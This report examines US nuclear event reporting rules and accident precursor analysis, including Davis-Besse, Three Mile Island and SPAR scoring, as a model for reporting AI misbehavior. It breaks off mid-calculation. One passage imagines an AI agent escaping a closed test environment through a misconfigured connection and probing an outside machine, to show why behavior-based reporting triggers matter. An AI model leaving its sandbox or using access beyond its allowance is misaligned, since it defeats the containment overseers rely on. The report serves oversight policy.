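# Nuclear Event Reporting and Accident Precursor Analysis as Models for Reporting AI Misbehavior

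## Background: reactor accidents, precursors and the AI reporting question

Accident precursor analysis is the study of events that went part of the way to a serious accident and then stopped. One of its oldest and most quantitative forms comes from the US commercial nuclear industry. Plant operators must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, when an important safety barrier turns out to be seriously degraded, even if no radioactivity escaped. Analysts working for the agency then estimate how close the event came to damaging the reactor core.

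Nuclear event reporting is a possible model for artificial intelligence. An AI system can get past a safeguard without causing harm or damage, and a rule that requires reports only after harm or damage would not cover such an event. How much of the nuclear method could apply to AI depends on how the method works, which in turn depends on a few facts about reactors.

### How a reactor stays safe

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. To stop the reaction, control rods drop into the core and end it within seconds, which engineers call a reactor trip, or scram. The core still produces heat after a trip because the fragments left over from fission are radioactive and heat the fuel as they decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of full power at the moment of shutdown, about 1.5 percent an hour later and still near half a percent after a day. A plant that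 delivers 900 megawatts of electricity makes roughly 2,700 megawatts of heat, so an hour after shutdown its core still gives off some 40 megawatts. If no water carries that heat away, the fuel overheats and eventually melts, so much of reactor safety consists of keeping water on the core.

Three physical barriers separate a reactor's radioactive material from the public. The first is the fuel cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the uranium pellets. The second is the coolant boundary, which consists of the steel vessel, pipes and valves that contain the cooling water. In a pressurized water reactor, this water is at about 150 atmospheres. The third is the containment, a thick concrete and steel building designed to hold whatever gets through the other two. The failure of one barrier can cause another to fail. If a hole in the coolant boundary lets out enough water to uncover the fuel,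 the fuel overheats and destroys its cladding.

So plants also have safety systems designed to keep the physical barriers intact. In the steam generators, the reactor's heat passes into a second water loop, which drives the turbine. If the normal water supply to the steam generators stops, auxiliary feedwater pumps take over. Emergency core cooling pumps force water into the reactor if it leaks, and diesel generators and batteries supply power when the grid fails. In the broad sense, a safety barrier is any physical, technical or human layer that must fail before an accident leads to the outcome everyone is trying to prevent, so these systems and the plant's operators are barriers too.

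Most safety systems have two or more parallel sets of equipment, called trains, any one of which can do the job. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together only once in 10,000 demands. But suppose one pipe feeds both pumps, and a maintenance crew sometimes leaves its valve shut, which disables the pair once in 1,000 demands. The pair now fails about 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, eleven times the independent rate, and a third pump on the same pipe would barely help. This is called common-cause failure, and it is the usual reason redundancy gives less protection than expected.

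The worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power happened at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, lists six human, design and mechanical failures that preliminary information pointed to. The first is that both auxiliary feedwater trains were valved out of service when the main feedwater failed, so neither could deliver water.

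US reactor risk models, called probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), estimate the probability of core damage, which they treat as the end state. A PRA traces the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and combines the failure probabilities of the parts. Core damage is a sensible end state because most of a plant's radioactive material is in the fuel, and nearly every path to a large release involves a damaged core. What happens afterwards depends on the containment, the weather and who lives downwind, all of which are much harder to model. An accident can therefore reach the end state and do little harm, which matters later when this report turns to AI. The Three Mile Island accident melted about half the core and got through nearly every layer of protection the plant had, but the containment held, little radioactivity escaped, and there were few if any injuries.

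### Initiating events, degraded conditions and precursors

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes an initiating event as a disturbance that requires the safety barriers to work. For example, when a storm brings down the power lines to a plant, the reactor trips and the diesel generators have to start.

A degraded condition is a period in which a barrier was impaired or unavailable, whether or not it was needed. For example, a technician might test one of those diesel generators and find that it would not have started at any time in the past three weeks. There was no storm in those weeks, but one that cut off grid power would have left the plant relying on its other generator alone. Such a period can count even if nobody made a mistake, since the NRC program can also include equipment that was out of service for testing or maintenance.

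A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of an accident sequence. If the storm arrives while one generator is dead, and the other one starts and carries the load, the plant has gone several steps along the path to core damage and stopped at the last working barrier. (In the NRC program the word has a narrower, numerical meaning, since an event earns the name only if its score passes a set threshold.)

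Precursor analysis assumes that accidents consist mostly of events that have already occurred, either separately or in combinations that happened to stop short of an accident. Where this holds, a regulator can learn about accidents that have not yet happened. A case involving a relief valve in Ohio persuaded the American nuclear industry of this.

### Davis-Besse, 1977, and Three Mile Island, 1979

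On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo was about six months old. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied its reactor and the one at Three Mile Island, which Devanney calls nearly identical in *A Little Background*. That evening, a false signal in a control system cut off feedwater to a steam generator. The reactor's coolant then lost less heat, so it warmed and expanded, and its pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stayed open because a relay was missing from its control circuit.

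That relay had presumably been missing for some time, so Davis-Besse had a degraded condition that nobody knew about until the false signal caused the initiating event, the loss of feedwater. Coolant poured out through the open valve. According to an NRC account, pressure in the system dropped from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. The crew eventually worked out where the water was going and shut the block valve, a second valve on the same line. The core was undamaged. The plant was still working up to full power for the first time, so there was also less decay heat to remove than there might have been.

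Eighteen months later the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island. The feedwater stopped, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and failed to close. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took it to mean that the valve had shut, but the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held.

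The high-pressure emergency pumps had started automatically and could have replaced the lost water, but the operators cut them back because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure. They had been trained to avoid overfilling that tank. The open relief valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water moved up into the tank while steam formed elsewhere in the system, and the gauge read high even though the reactor was losing water. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of the 1977 event, later defended the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He describes his own plant's event as starting almost exactly like theirs, and his crew had also cut back the pumps.

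The Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had shut the block valve, or if they had left the emergency cooling pumps alone. Well before March 1979, several organizations held pieces of the knowledge the operators needed to take either of those two steps.

The plant's owner, Toledo Edison, had the information first and did not hide it. The NRC's *Loss of Reactor Coolant Pressure*, an early notice of the event, records that the company told the agency's regional office in Chicago about the failed valve. A written licensee event report, the standard form for such events, followed on 7 October 1977, less than two weeks after the event. So the regulator knew that a reactor had lost much of its pressure through a stuck valve. But the NRC account that gives the pressure figures appears under the heading "valve malfunctions", next to an item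 about a faulty relay on a different valve. It described the hardware correctly but left out the more alarming fact that trained operators had misread a leak.

Babcock & Wilcox knew that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before Three Mile Island, but it did not tell its customers. One of its senior engineers recognized the danger revealed by the Davis-Besse incident. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, he warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions about when they could safely turn the high-pressure pumps down. The warning got lost inside the company and never reached the plants. If it had, the Three Mile Island crew might well have left the pumps running.

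Toledo Edison filed its report on time and described the event accurately. But nobody was responsible for using the report to work out what would happen if the next crew were slower to find the leak, or the next reactor were at full power, and then sending the answer to every control room with the same valve.

### The recommendations that created precursor analysis

Six months before the accident, an expert group had asked for roughly that job to be created. The report on Davis-Besse had by then been in the NRC's files for eleven months. In 1975 the NRC had published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The study proved controversial, and the agency set up the group, an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*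 (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) urged the agency to make more use of operating data. The group asked that "potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appear" get the same kind of analysis as the study's hypothetical accidents, with peer review of the results. The NRC now treats that passage as the origin of its program.

After the accident, the NRC commissioned a special inquiry, usually called the Rogovin inquiry after the lawyer who led it, into what had happened and how the utility and the agency itself had behaved. It concluded that "systematic evaluation of operating experience must be undertaken on an industrywide basis", by the companies as well as the regulator, since the companies had the greatest direct stake in safe operation. The agency set up a new office to analyze operating data. The NRC's *Task I.E*, the part of the post-accident action plan that covered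 this work, lists plant owners, reactor vendors and foreign experience among the sources its program was to bring together. Including vendors made sense after the experience with Babcock & Wilcox.

The NRC today credits both the Lewis Committee and the Rogovin inquiry with the creation of the Accident Sequence Precursor program, though the dates somewhat favor the Lewis Committee. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memo from the agency's director of research, says the program began in 1979, partly because of the Lewis Committee's findings. The Rogovin report came out in January 1980. The program's first results appeared in Minarick and Kukielka (1982), *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, which reviewed the event reports that US plants filed from 1969 to 1979 and identified the events that formed part of a possible severe accident.

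Davis-Besse was among them. The NRC sheet on the event lists the missing relay as the cause. Unlike the heading "valve malfunctions", the sheet also shows the stuck valve as the start of a sequence, a small loss-of-coolant accident, and follows the branches to possible core damage. According to a note on the diagram, one of the failures along the way requires the operators not to close the block valve, which was the mistake the crew at Three Mile Island made. The analysts had the benefit of hindsight, and the same sheet might not have stood out among other reports in 1977. But the information on it about the valve, the relay and the leak was available in October of that year.

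### The reporting question for AI

AI loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, though definitions differ on how lasting this must be. If this is the outcome to prevent, the barriers, in the nuclear sense, are the limits on what a system can reach, the monitoring of what it does, the people who approve its actions and the means of switching it off. Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools, a programming job inside a closed test environment meant to have no internet access. The agent finds a misconfigured connection, uses it to get out and explore an outside machine, then returns to finish the job. It steals and damages nothing, and somebody fixes the connection the next morning.

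Whether anyone outside the company hears of this event depends on what triggers the duty to report. Under a harm trigger, the duty starts when damage occurs, so this event would leave no record. Under a behavior trigger, it starts when a system acts in a specified way, such as leaving an environment without permission, so the event would be reported whatever followed. A harm trigger has the advantage that damage is fairly easy to recognize and reports stay few. A behavior trigger requires someone to specify in advance which behaviors count, and if the list is too broad, important reports will get lost among the rest. But the stuck valve in Ohio did no damage to the core either, so an authority that received only reports of harm would have first learned of that sequence from Three Mile Island.

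The same history shows that a reporting trigger alone may not prevent an accident. The Davis-Besse report reached the regulator, but the accident still happened because no one worked out where the sequence of events could lead or passed the lesson on to the other plants. A reporting duty for AI would need both steps, and tracing sequences is harder to copy. Reactor analysts in 1979 had WASH-1400, an agreed end state and plants whose pumps and valves they could list. For AI loss of control, people would first have to agree on what the sequences are.

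## The US rules that make a degraded barrier reportable

Two federal regulations specify what a US nuclear plant must tell the NRC when something goes wrong. 10 CFR 50.72 (section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) covers urgent telephone calls, and 10 CFR 50.73 covers the written licensee event report (LER). Most of the events they list involve no radioactive release or injury. A plant must report them because a safety barrier failed, or because there was good reason to think it would have failed if needed.

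Both rules took shape after Three Mile Island. In February 1980 the NRC issued a telephone rule that took effect immediately, without the usual public comment. It covered twelve types of event, and many later commenters found parts of it vague or too broad. DeYoung (1983), in *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events At Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, sent Congress the revised rule, which took effect in January 1984. By then the NRC knew that some of the calls it required were of no use to it, such as those made when a worker with chest pains went to hospital, or when a ventilation stack monitor rose by a few percent while radiation stayed 100,000 times below the limit.

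The agency also narrowed a proposal to make plants report any uncontrolled release that led them to evacuate a building. Ten commenters called the proposal unclear and counterproductive, because a crew that had to report every evacuation might hesitate to evacuate. The final wording applied only to events that significantly hampered staff in their safety duties.

The NRC published the LER rule in July 1983. It replaced the separate lists of reportable occurrences in each plant's license documents, and one of its stated purposes was to help identify accident precursors.

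### Calls and written reports

The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of 50.72, sets three deadlines for calls. A plant has one hour to call after it declares an emergency, or after its operators depart from the technical specifications (the operating limits in its license) to protect the public in an emergency. The NRC decided against a shorter deadline in 1983 because it did not want to interfere with operators during the first critical minutes.

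The four-hour calls are mostly for sudden disturbances. They include an unplanned trip of a running reactor, the start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require, and an event in which emergency cooling water enters the reactor or should have entered it. DeYoung's notice illustrates "should have" with operators who lock out the emergency pumps after a genuine signal, so that no water flows. The Three Mile Island crew did something similar when they cut the pumps back. A plant must also call within four hours about a safety matter on which it plans a news release, so that the NRC can answer questions from the public.

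Plants must report most of the other events, including seriously degraded barriers, within eight hours. The NRC might want to start a special inspection in response to these events within about a day.

The shift manager is usually responsible for calling the NRC and has a dedicated line to an officer in its operations center. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the people on shift will generally report an event if they are unsure whether it qualifies. After the first call, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its evaluations and any plant behavior it does not understand. This last requirement is useful because a crew that has misread a leak can still report that its instrument readings do not make sense together.

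The plant must submit a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the text of 50.73, requires the report to be clear to a reader who knows nuclear plants but not this one. The report must describe the state of the plant before the event, the equipment already out of service, the times, the known cause and mechanism of each failure, and how the plant discovered it. It must identify each failed part by manufacturer and model. If a safety train failed, the plant must estimate how long the train took to return to service after discovery. The report must assess the consequences, including what other equipment could have done the same job. It must also set out corrective actions, refer to similar past events at the plant, and name someone the NRC can telephone.

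Several of these items would have helped after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse. A model number lets someone look for the same valve at other plants. The 1983 rule also required a description of operator actions that affected the event, including whether an error came from failing to recognize what was happening, so the report would have had to cover the misread leak as well as the faulty valve. An analyst needs the list of alternative equipment to estimate how close the plant came to core damage.

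### Criteria that need no release

A plant can meet any of the following criteria without releasing radioactivity. One event often meets several of them.

| Event or condition | Telephone call | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Principal safety barrier seriously degraded | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Loss of a safety function | 8 hours, if the condition still exists at discovery | 60 days |
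| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours, once the shutdown starts | 60 days, if the plant completes the shutdown |
| Operation that the technical specifications prohibit | None | 60 days |
| One cause disables two trains of a system, or a train in each of several systems | None | 60 days |
| One cause could have stopped trains in different systems from working | None | 60 days |

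The principal safety barriers are the fuel cladding, the coolant boundary and the containment. An unanalyzed condition is a plant state that the plant's safety analysis does not cover. Since 1983 the NRC's examples have included pockets of gas or steam, called voids, that could stop water from carrying heat away from the core. They also include voids in instrument lines, because these can mislead operators about the state of the plant, as a gauge did at Three Mile Island.

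The safety functions are shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing residual heat, controlling releases and limiting the consequences of an accident. A plant must report anything that "could have prevented" a system from performing one of them. In 1999, commenters on a proposed amendment asked the NRC to change this to anything that "is preventing" the function, so that plants would not have to speculate, but the NRC refused. The existing wording covers a system that would have failed if it had been needed, even if it wasn't needed. It doesn't require the plant to assume a further random failure beyond the one it found.

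DeYoung's notice applies the test to a single failed pump. If the pump failed because somebody lubricated it wrongly, and the backup pump was lubricated the same way, there is reasonable doubt that the backup would have finished its job, so the plant must report the failure. If the cause was unrelated to the backup, the plant generally need not report it, because the rule exempts individual component failures when redundant equipment in the same system was available. The plant must report a serious human error that could have prevented a safety function, even if somebody corrected it in time.

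Some safety systems have only one train, such as the high pressure coolant injection system in boiling water reactors. In 1999, commenters saw no safety reason to report a failure of this system, because other systems could cool the core without it and standard technical specifications let it be out of service for 14 days. The NRC answered that the criterion applies to each system separately, even if another system could have done the same job. So a plant can be within its operating limits and still have to call the NRC about a failure, although it does not have to report planned maintenance.

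The single-cause criteria cover common-cause failure. One of the NRC's examples is a set of independent circuit breakers that were not qualified for the radiation they would be exposed to after a loss of coolant. Another is a wiring error that kept independent containment valves from closing tightly. Both conditions were reportable whether or not an accident had occurred.

Even the 1983 criterion for radioactive releases had little to do with harm. The NRC set the threshold so low that a release at that level would be less than 0.1 percent of what a plant may release in a year. DeYoung's notice explains that the threshold reflects how badly a plant's controls must have broken down for such a release to happen, rather than the effect of the release. A harm trigger and a behavior trigger can therefore be worded much alike and differ in where the regulator sets the threshold.

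### Which events count as serious

Neither regulation defines "seriously degraded". A commenter complained about this in 1999, and another thought the rule should be simple enough to use without a guidance document of more than 100 pages. The NRC replied that a rule cannot be worded precisely enough for every situation. It defines the phrase through examples in a guidance document called NUREG-1022.

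In September 2024, the NRC rewrote the examples for degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions in a second supplement to its *Event Report Guidelines*. Many of the examples pair a reportable condition with a similar one that is not reportable. A plant must report missing fire barriers if they leave redundant shutdown trains without enough separation, so that one fire could disable them all. It need not report if one train has lost its fire wrap but another is safe in a different fire area. Voids that could impede cooling are reportable, but voids that an earlier analysis found insignificant are not. A steam generator tube worn enough to need repair is not seriously degraded if it still meets the plant's limits for strength and leakage.

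One of the supplement's examples of a degraded barrier shows how far a barrier can deteriorate before anyone sees it. Radioactivity in the coolant of a pressurized water reactor suggested that 6 to 12 fuel rods were leaking. When the plant shut down to refuel, the concentration of iodine-131 jumped from an average of 0.025 microcuries per milliliter to 11.45. Inspectors then found holes, typically the size of a pinhole, in about 300 rods, spread over 136 of the core's 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from repairs during the previous refueling had lodged near the bottom of the assemblies and worn through the cladding. The event was reportable because the failures were widespread and far more numerous than expected.

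In another example, workers found leaks at six of the flanges where control rod drives attach to the reactor vessel. About half of one section of the ring holding a flange together had corroded away, and two of the section's four bolt holes no longer gripped their bolts. The leaks came from aging gaskets. The plant had to report the damage because it exceeded what the engineering code for pressure vessels accepts. But a reporting rule covers only what somebody finds, and corrosion at Davis-Besse went undetected for years before 2002.

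In these examples, the person deciding whether to report can compare a crack or a leak rate with a limit published in an engineering standard, rather than decide from scratch what "serious" means. Where no such limit exists, they rely on engineering judgment.

### How a plant knows that equipment has failed

For pumps, valves and generators, the standard comes from the technical specifications. These list which equipment must be operable, meaning able to perform its specified safety function with the power, cooling and controls it depends on. They limit how long the plant may run with something inoperable and specify what it must do when that time runs out. They also require regular surveillance tests, such as starting a standby diesel generator every month, and a failed test has consequences because the plant agreed beforehand on what counts as passing.

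Under NUREG-1022, plants assume that equipment that fails a test failed at the time of the test, rather than that it had been broken since the last successful one. The exception is when there is firm evidence, such as the cause of the failure, that it failed earlier. This assumption can determine whether a plant has to report the failure.

Suppose the diesel generator that would not have started for three weeks is one of two at its plant, and the plant's technical specifications allow one to be out of service for three days. The generator fails its monthly test, so the operators declare it inoperable, which starts the three-day limit. They confirm that the other generator works. The plant still has emergency power, so it has not lost the safety function, and the failure of one component doesn't require a call.

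If the mechanics replace a part that could have broken at any time, and finish within three days, the plant treats the failure as new. It stayed within its limits and has nothing to report under these criteria. If they instead find that a technician left a fuel valve shut after maintenance 21 days earlier, they have firm evidence that the plant ran for 21 days in a condition that its technical specifications permit for three. The plant must then send an LER within 60 days. The report would describe the valve and the maintenance error and state that the other generator was available.

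Suppose also that the other generator was down for eight hours of maintenance during those three weeks. For those eight hours the plant had no working emergency generator, although nobody knew it. The plant must now also report a lost safety function in its LER. The matching criterion for telephone calls covers only conditions that still exist at discovery, so it would not apply. The plant might still have to call if it judges that those eight hours were an unanalyzed condition. If the technician had shut the fuel valves on both generators, so that neither could start, the plant would have to call within eight hours. It would also have to cite the lost function, the prohibited operation and the single cause of both failures in its LER.

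The NRC cites an actual case in which an annual inspection found worn or cracked bearings on both diesel generators at a plant. The generators had been running before the inspection, but the plant still had to report because there was reasonable doubt that the generators could run for as long as an emergency might require.

These rules depend on a written standard for what each piece of equipment must do, and for how long. An AI developer without such a standard for its monitoring system could test the system every week and still not know whether a poor result was reportable.

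### Calls that prove unnecessary

A plant that must call within eight hours will sometimes report an event that turns out not to be reportable. It can retract the report by telephoning again and explaining why the event did not qualify. Retractions have no time limit, but most come soon after engineers or managers review the event.

The 2024 supplement describes a false alarm of this kind. During a shutdown, a plant tested its fuel by "sipping", or checking for radioactive material leaking from damaged rods. The tests confirmed four leaks and indicated twelve possible ones, and the plant notified the NRC after testing the twelve only once. Further tests and help from the fuel's manufacturer showed that none of the twelve was a leak. Radioactive material caught in deposits on the fuel had caused the readings. The event was not reportable, and the supplement says the plant could have waited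 before calling.

That advice follows from a new definition of discovery. Usually a condition counts as discovered when it occurs or when somebody finds it. But if plant staff cannot readily tell whether a barrier is seriously degraded, the condition now counts as discovered when an evaluation finds that it is. The NRC made the change because the old practice led to plants calling in reports and then retracting them, which it considered an unwarranted burden on itself and the plants.

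The drawback is that a plant with an ambiguous finding can now wait longer before reporting it, whether or not the NRC intended this. The supplement sets no deadline for the evaluation and requires only that the effort match the potential safety significance. The Commission's 1983 policy was that a plant in doubt about whether to report should report. The supplement quotes the 1983 passage on engineering judgment at length but leaves out the sentence about doubt.

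### The 2000 amendment

The NRC made its most extensive revision of the two rules in 2000, effective January 2001, because it wanted fewer reports on matters of little safety significance. It extended the deadline for an LER from 30 days to 60 so that plants could finish looking for root causes and amend their reports less often. Plants now had eight hours to phone in a degraded barrier, instead of one hour for a running reactor and four for one that was shut down. They no longer had to report conditions that had ended more than three years before discovery.

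The hardest argument was over degraded components. The old rules required a report whenever a plant was outside its design basis, the set of conditions its designers had planned for, which led to many reports of trivial deviations. The NRC proposed to drop that criterion and add one for single components. A plant would have to report a component whose ability to do its job was significantly degraded if the same problem could reasonably be expected in similar components at the plant.

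The NRC received 27 letters, 24 from companies that ran nuclear plants and two from utility organizations. Most commenters objected strongly. They argued that existing criteria would cover anything important and that phrases such as "significantly degraded" could be interpreted in different ways. They also said that plants would have to screen every component failure in case it was reportable, which would increase the number of insignificant reports when the aim was to reduce it.

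The NRC kept the idea but narrowed it to the last criterion in the table, which covers a single cause that could have stopped two or more trains in different systems from performing their safety functions. It excluded normal wear and dependencies already in the approved design, such as two pumps that share a power supply. Events that meet the criterion may call for action at other plants as well as the one reporting, according to *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Travers, 2000), the staff paper that submitted the final rule to the commissioners.

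The compromise made the criterion much easier to apply, since "could have prevented" already had a settled meaning. But the original version would also have caught a worrying defect in one component before it threatened a second train. Part 21, a separate regulation on reporting defects, covers some of these defects and applies to suppliers too. The lost coverage still matters because a pattern like the sticking relief valves in Babcock & Wilcox reactors starts with one faulty component.

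The industry also wanted to stop reporting invalid actuations, in which a safety system starts because of, for example, a dropped electrical lead during testing. Commenters said that these reports would alarm the public needlessly, and one argued that they gave plants an incentive to disable safety systems during maintenance. The NRC still needed the information because an invalid actuation is an unplanned demand on the equipment, which helps the agency estimate the equipment's reliability. The NRC let plants telephone the details within 60 days instead of submitting a written report, and argued that the lighter burden would weaken any incentive to disable the systems.

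Two changes to the required contents of an LER affect later analysis. The NRC moved the detailed questions about human error, including whether operators had failed to recognize the true nature of an event, from the rule into guidance. The rule now requires only a discussion of each root cause related to human performance. The NRC had also proposed that every LER list the equipment operators could have used if something else had failed. Companies replied that the number of possible further failures was infinite. The agency settled for a narrower list, and only for events during shutdown, when analysts had found it hardest to learn what equipment was available. For other events, it could usually get the information by calling the plant.

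### The dispute over non-emergency calls

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to go much further and remove the requirement for immediate reports of all non-emergency events, according to the NRC's notice of the petition. Plants would still have to submit LERs. The case for the change is that the NRC also has inspectors at the plants and receives written reports on many of the same events. An urgent call has little value if nobody at headquarters needs to act that day, and plants later retract some of the calls.

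Magnuson (2019) opposed the proposal in *Comment on FR Doc # 2018-25273*, asking the NRC to keep the calls and to rename non-emergency events "significant events". His objection to the name was reasonable, since the category includes a seriously degraded barrier at a reactor.

In 2021 the commissioners told their staff to work on a narrower change. The staff could not shift the job of gathering information from the companies to the inspectors, and had to stop if the change would unacceptably reduce the agency's awareness of events. The resulting *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024) would remove six kinds of call, including those for lost safety functions and for safety systems that start in response to real conditions. It would keep the calls for degraded barriers, unanalyzed conditions, required shutdowns, reactor trips and emergency departures from the technical specifications.

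The staff estimated the net benefit at $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the lifetime of the rule, depending on the discount rate, or around $40,000 to $50,000 for each of the country's 90 or so reactors. The staff conceded that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. The NRC typically posts a call on its website by the next business day, whereas an LER can take two months. 50.73 has no matching criterion for three of the six categories: planned news releases, contaminated people taken to hospital, and major losses of communications or emergency assessment capability. Plants would no longer have to report these events under either rule unless they met some other criterion.

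One staff member formally refused to concur, objecting that the change reduced openness, moved work onto inspectors despite the commissioners' instruction, and did not fully consider new reactor designs, and that no one had shown how the NRC would make up for the lost awareness. An alternate view from the staff was to keep the calls about safety systems and lost functions but allow plants more than eight hours to make them. With savings this small, that seems the better option. Plants would be under less time pressure, and the NRC would still learn within days that a safety function had been lost.

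In July 2026, 50.72 still contained all six criteria, and NRC's *Petition for Rulemaking Dockets for 2018* lists the petition as under consideration. The petition's clearest result so far is the 2024 supplement, which the agency wrote to address some of the industry's concerns without waiting for a new rule.

### Part 53 and Executive Order 14300

The current rules fit the reactors that existed when the NRC wrote them. Their list of safety systems includes the emergency cooling systems of pressurized and boiling water reactors, and even the hydroelectric units that supply emergency power at one plant, Oconee in South Carolina. A reactor cooled by gas or molten salt might have none of this equipment.

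Part 53, which the NRC published as a final rule on 30 March 2026, is a voluntary alternative route to a license, designed for any reactor technology. It has its own reporting sections, 53.1630 for immediate notifications and 53.1640 for LERs, but it differs more from the older licensing rules in how a plant identifies its important equipment. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that probabilistic risk assessment mostly plays a complementary role under the older rules, but is central under Part 53 to classifying equipment by its importance to safety.

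This reopens a question from 2000. The NRC's own advisory committee had recommended that each plant report on a list of systems chosen for their importance to risk at that plant. Most commenters thought this would cost too much and said the criteria for these lists were not ready. The agency instead put a single list in the rule for all plants, partly because plants classified the same equipment differently. Some did not count their emergency diesel generators among their official safety features. An applicant under Part 53 has to do much of the analysis for a plant-specific list anyway, which makes such a list more practical, although reports from different plants would probably become harder to compare. AI developers, whose safeguards differ from one company to the next, would face the same choice between a common list and company-specific ones.

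Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. As of mid-July 2026, neither reporting rule had changed under the order; 50.72 was last amended in March 2023 and 50.73 in 2007. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency calling it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes another final rule, published on 3 November, on contested licensing hearings.

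Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the further rules planned as of 1 September. None of the titles mentions event reporting, but two of the rules are broad enough to include it. One, proposed in July, covers reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. According to Power Magazine, it combines 17 measures and amends both Part 50 and Part 53. The NRC expected to finish it in February 2027. The other, on licensing, decommissioning and "operational oversight", was due to be proposed in mid-September and finalized in March 2027.

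## How the Accident Sequence Precursor program scores an event

In November 2023, the South Texas Unit 1 reactor had two trains of its chilled water system out of service at once. Two months later, two of its steam relief valves developed faults. The plant reported both problems under the same criterion, as conditions that could have prevented a safety function. The chilled water fault added about 4 in 10 million to the chance of core damage and the valve faults about 2 in a billion, according to the NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025), which analyzes a third fault at the plant. Events reported under one criterion can therefore differ in risk by a factor of 200, and the Accident Sequence Precursor program measures that difference.

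### Screening and analyst review

Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory, a research laboratory under contract to the NRC, read the LERs first. The NRC has them keep any event that meets at least one of five criteria:

- The reactor tripped unexpectedly and there was a complication, such as two control rods failing to drop, the turbine failing to trip, or an auxiliary feedwater train being out for maintenance.
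- The reactor tripped because of a fault that can start a core damage sequence, such as a loss of offsite power, a coolant leak or a ruptured steam generator tube.
- At least one train of an important safety system could not do its job.
- The plant's own estimate of the core damage probability is one in a million or more.
- The reviewer judges from experience that the event could have led to core damage.

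About 85 percent of LERs meet none of these criteria and are screened out. In 2024, this was 141 of 165 LERs (Hunter 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

An NRC analyst then reviews the rest and can often dismiss an event without a detailed analysis, sometimes because the equipment would have worked after all. Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois declared an emergency cooling system inoperable because of air in its pipes, but a contractor later calculated that there was too little air to stop the system from working. The analyst can also dismiss a condition that lasted for less time than the technical specifications allow. At Calvert Cliffs Unit 1 in Maryland, an electrical fault would have tripped a diesel generator's breaker for nine days, but the limit was 14 days. The analyst calculated a score anyway, and it was one in 10 million.

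If neither reason applies, the analyst can try a bounding calculation, which assumes that the equipment failed completely and stayed failed for as long as the facts permit. If the event scores too low even under these assumptions, it needs no detailed analysis.

### Event trees and fault trees

For the remaining events, the analyst uses a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model, the NRC's own probabilistic risk assessment of the plant involved. The model consists mainly of two kinds of diagram.

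An event tree begins with an initiating event and splits into two branches at each safety function the plant needs, one for success and one for failure. Every path through the tree ends in either a safe plant or core damage. A fault tree starts from the failure of one of these functions, such as the loss of all emergency power, and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The basic events at the bottom, such as a pump that does not start or an operator who misses a step, each have a probability. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause core damage, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

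Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, kept their model of a generic pressurized water reactor deliberately simple, but it still has 11 event trees, 77 fault trees, 249 basic events and more than two million cut sets.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a model with a single sequence. Loss of offsite power is a good choice because it accounts for most of the risk from internal events at some plants, according to INL's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024), one of the studies that supply data for the SPAR models. Suppose a plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year, which is close to the rate in the model by Ayoub and colleagues. It has two diesel generators, A and B, and each fails once in 50 times when needed. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power or cool the core some other way, and 3.5 percent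 of the time they don't manage it. Core damage requires all of these things to go wrong:

0.03 per year × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.035 = 4.2×10⁻⁷ per year

Now suppose somebody discovers that generator A was dead. The analyst sets the basic event for A to TRUE, which makes its failure certain, and leaves everything else at its modeled probability:

0.03 per year × 1 × 0.02 × 0.035 = 2.1×10⁻⁵ per year

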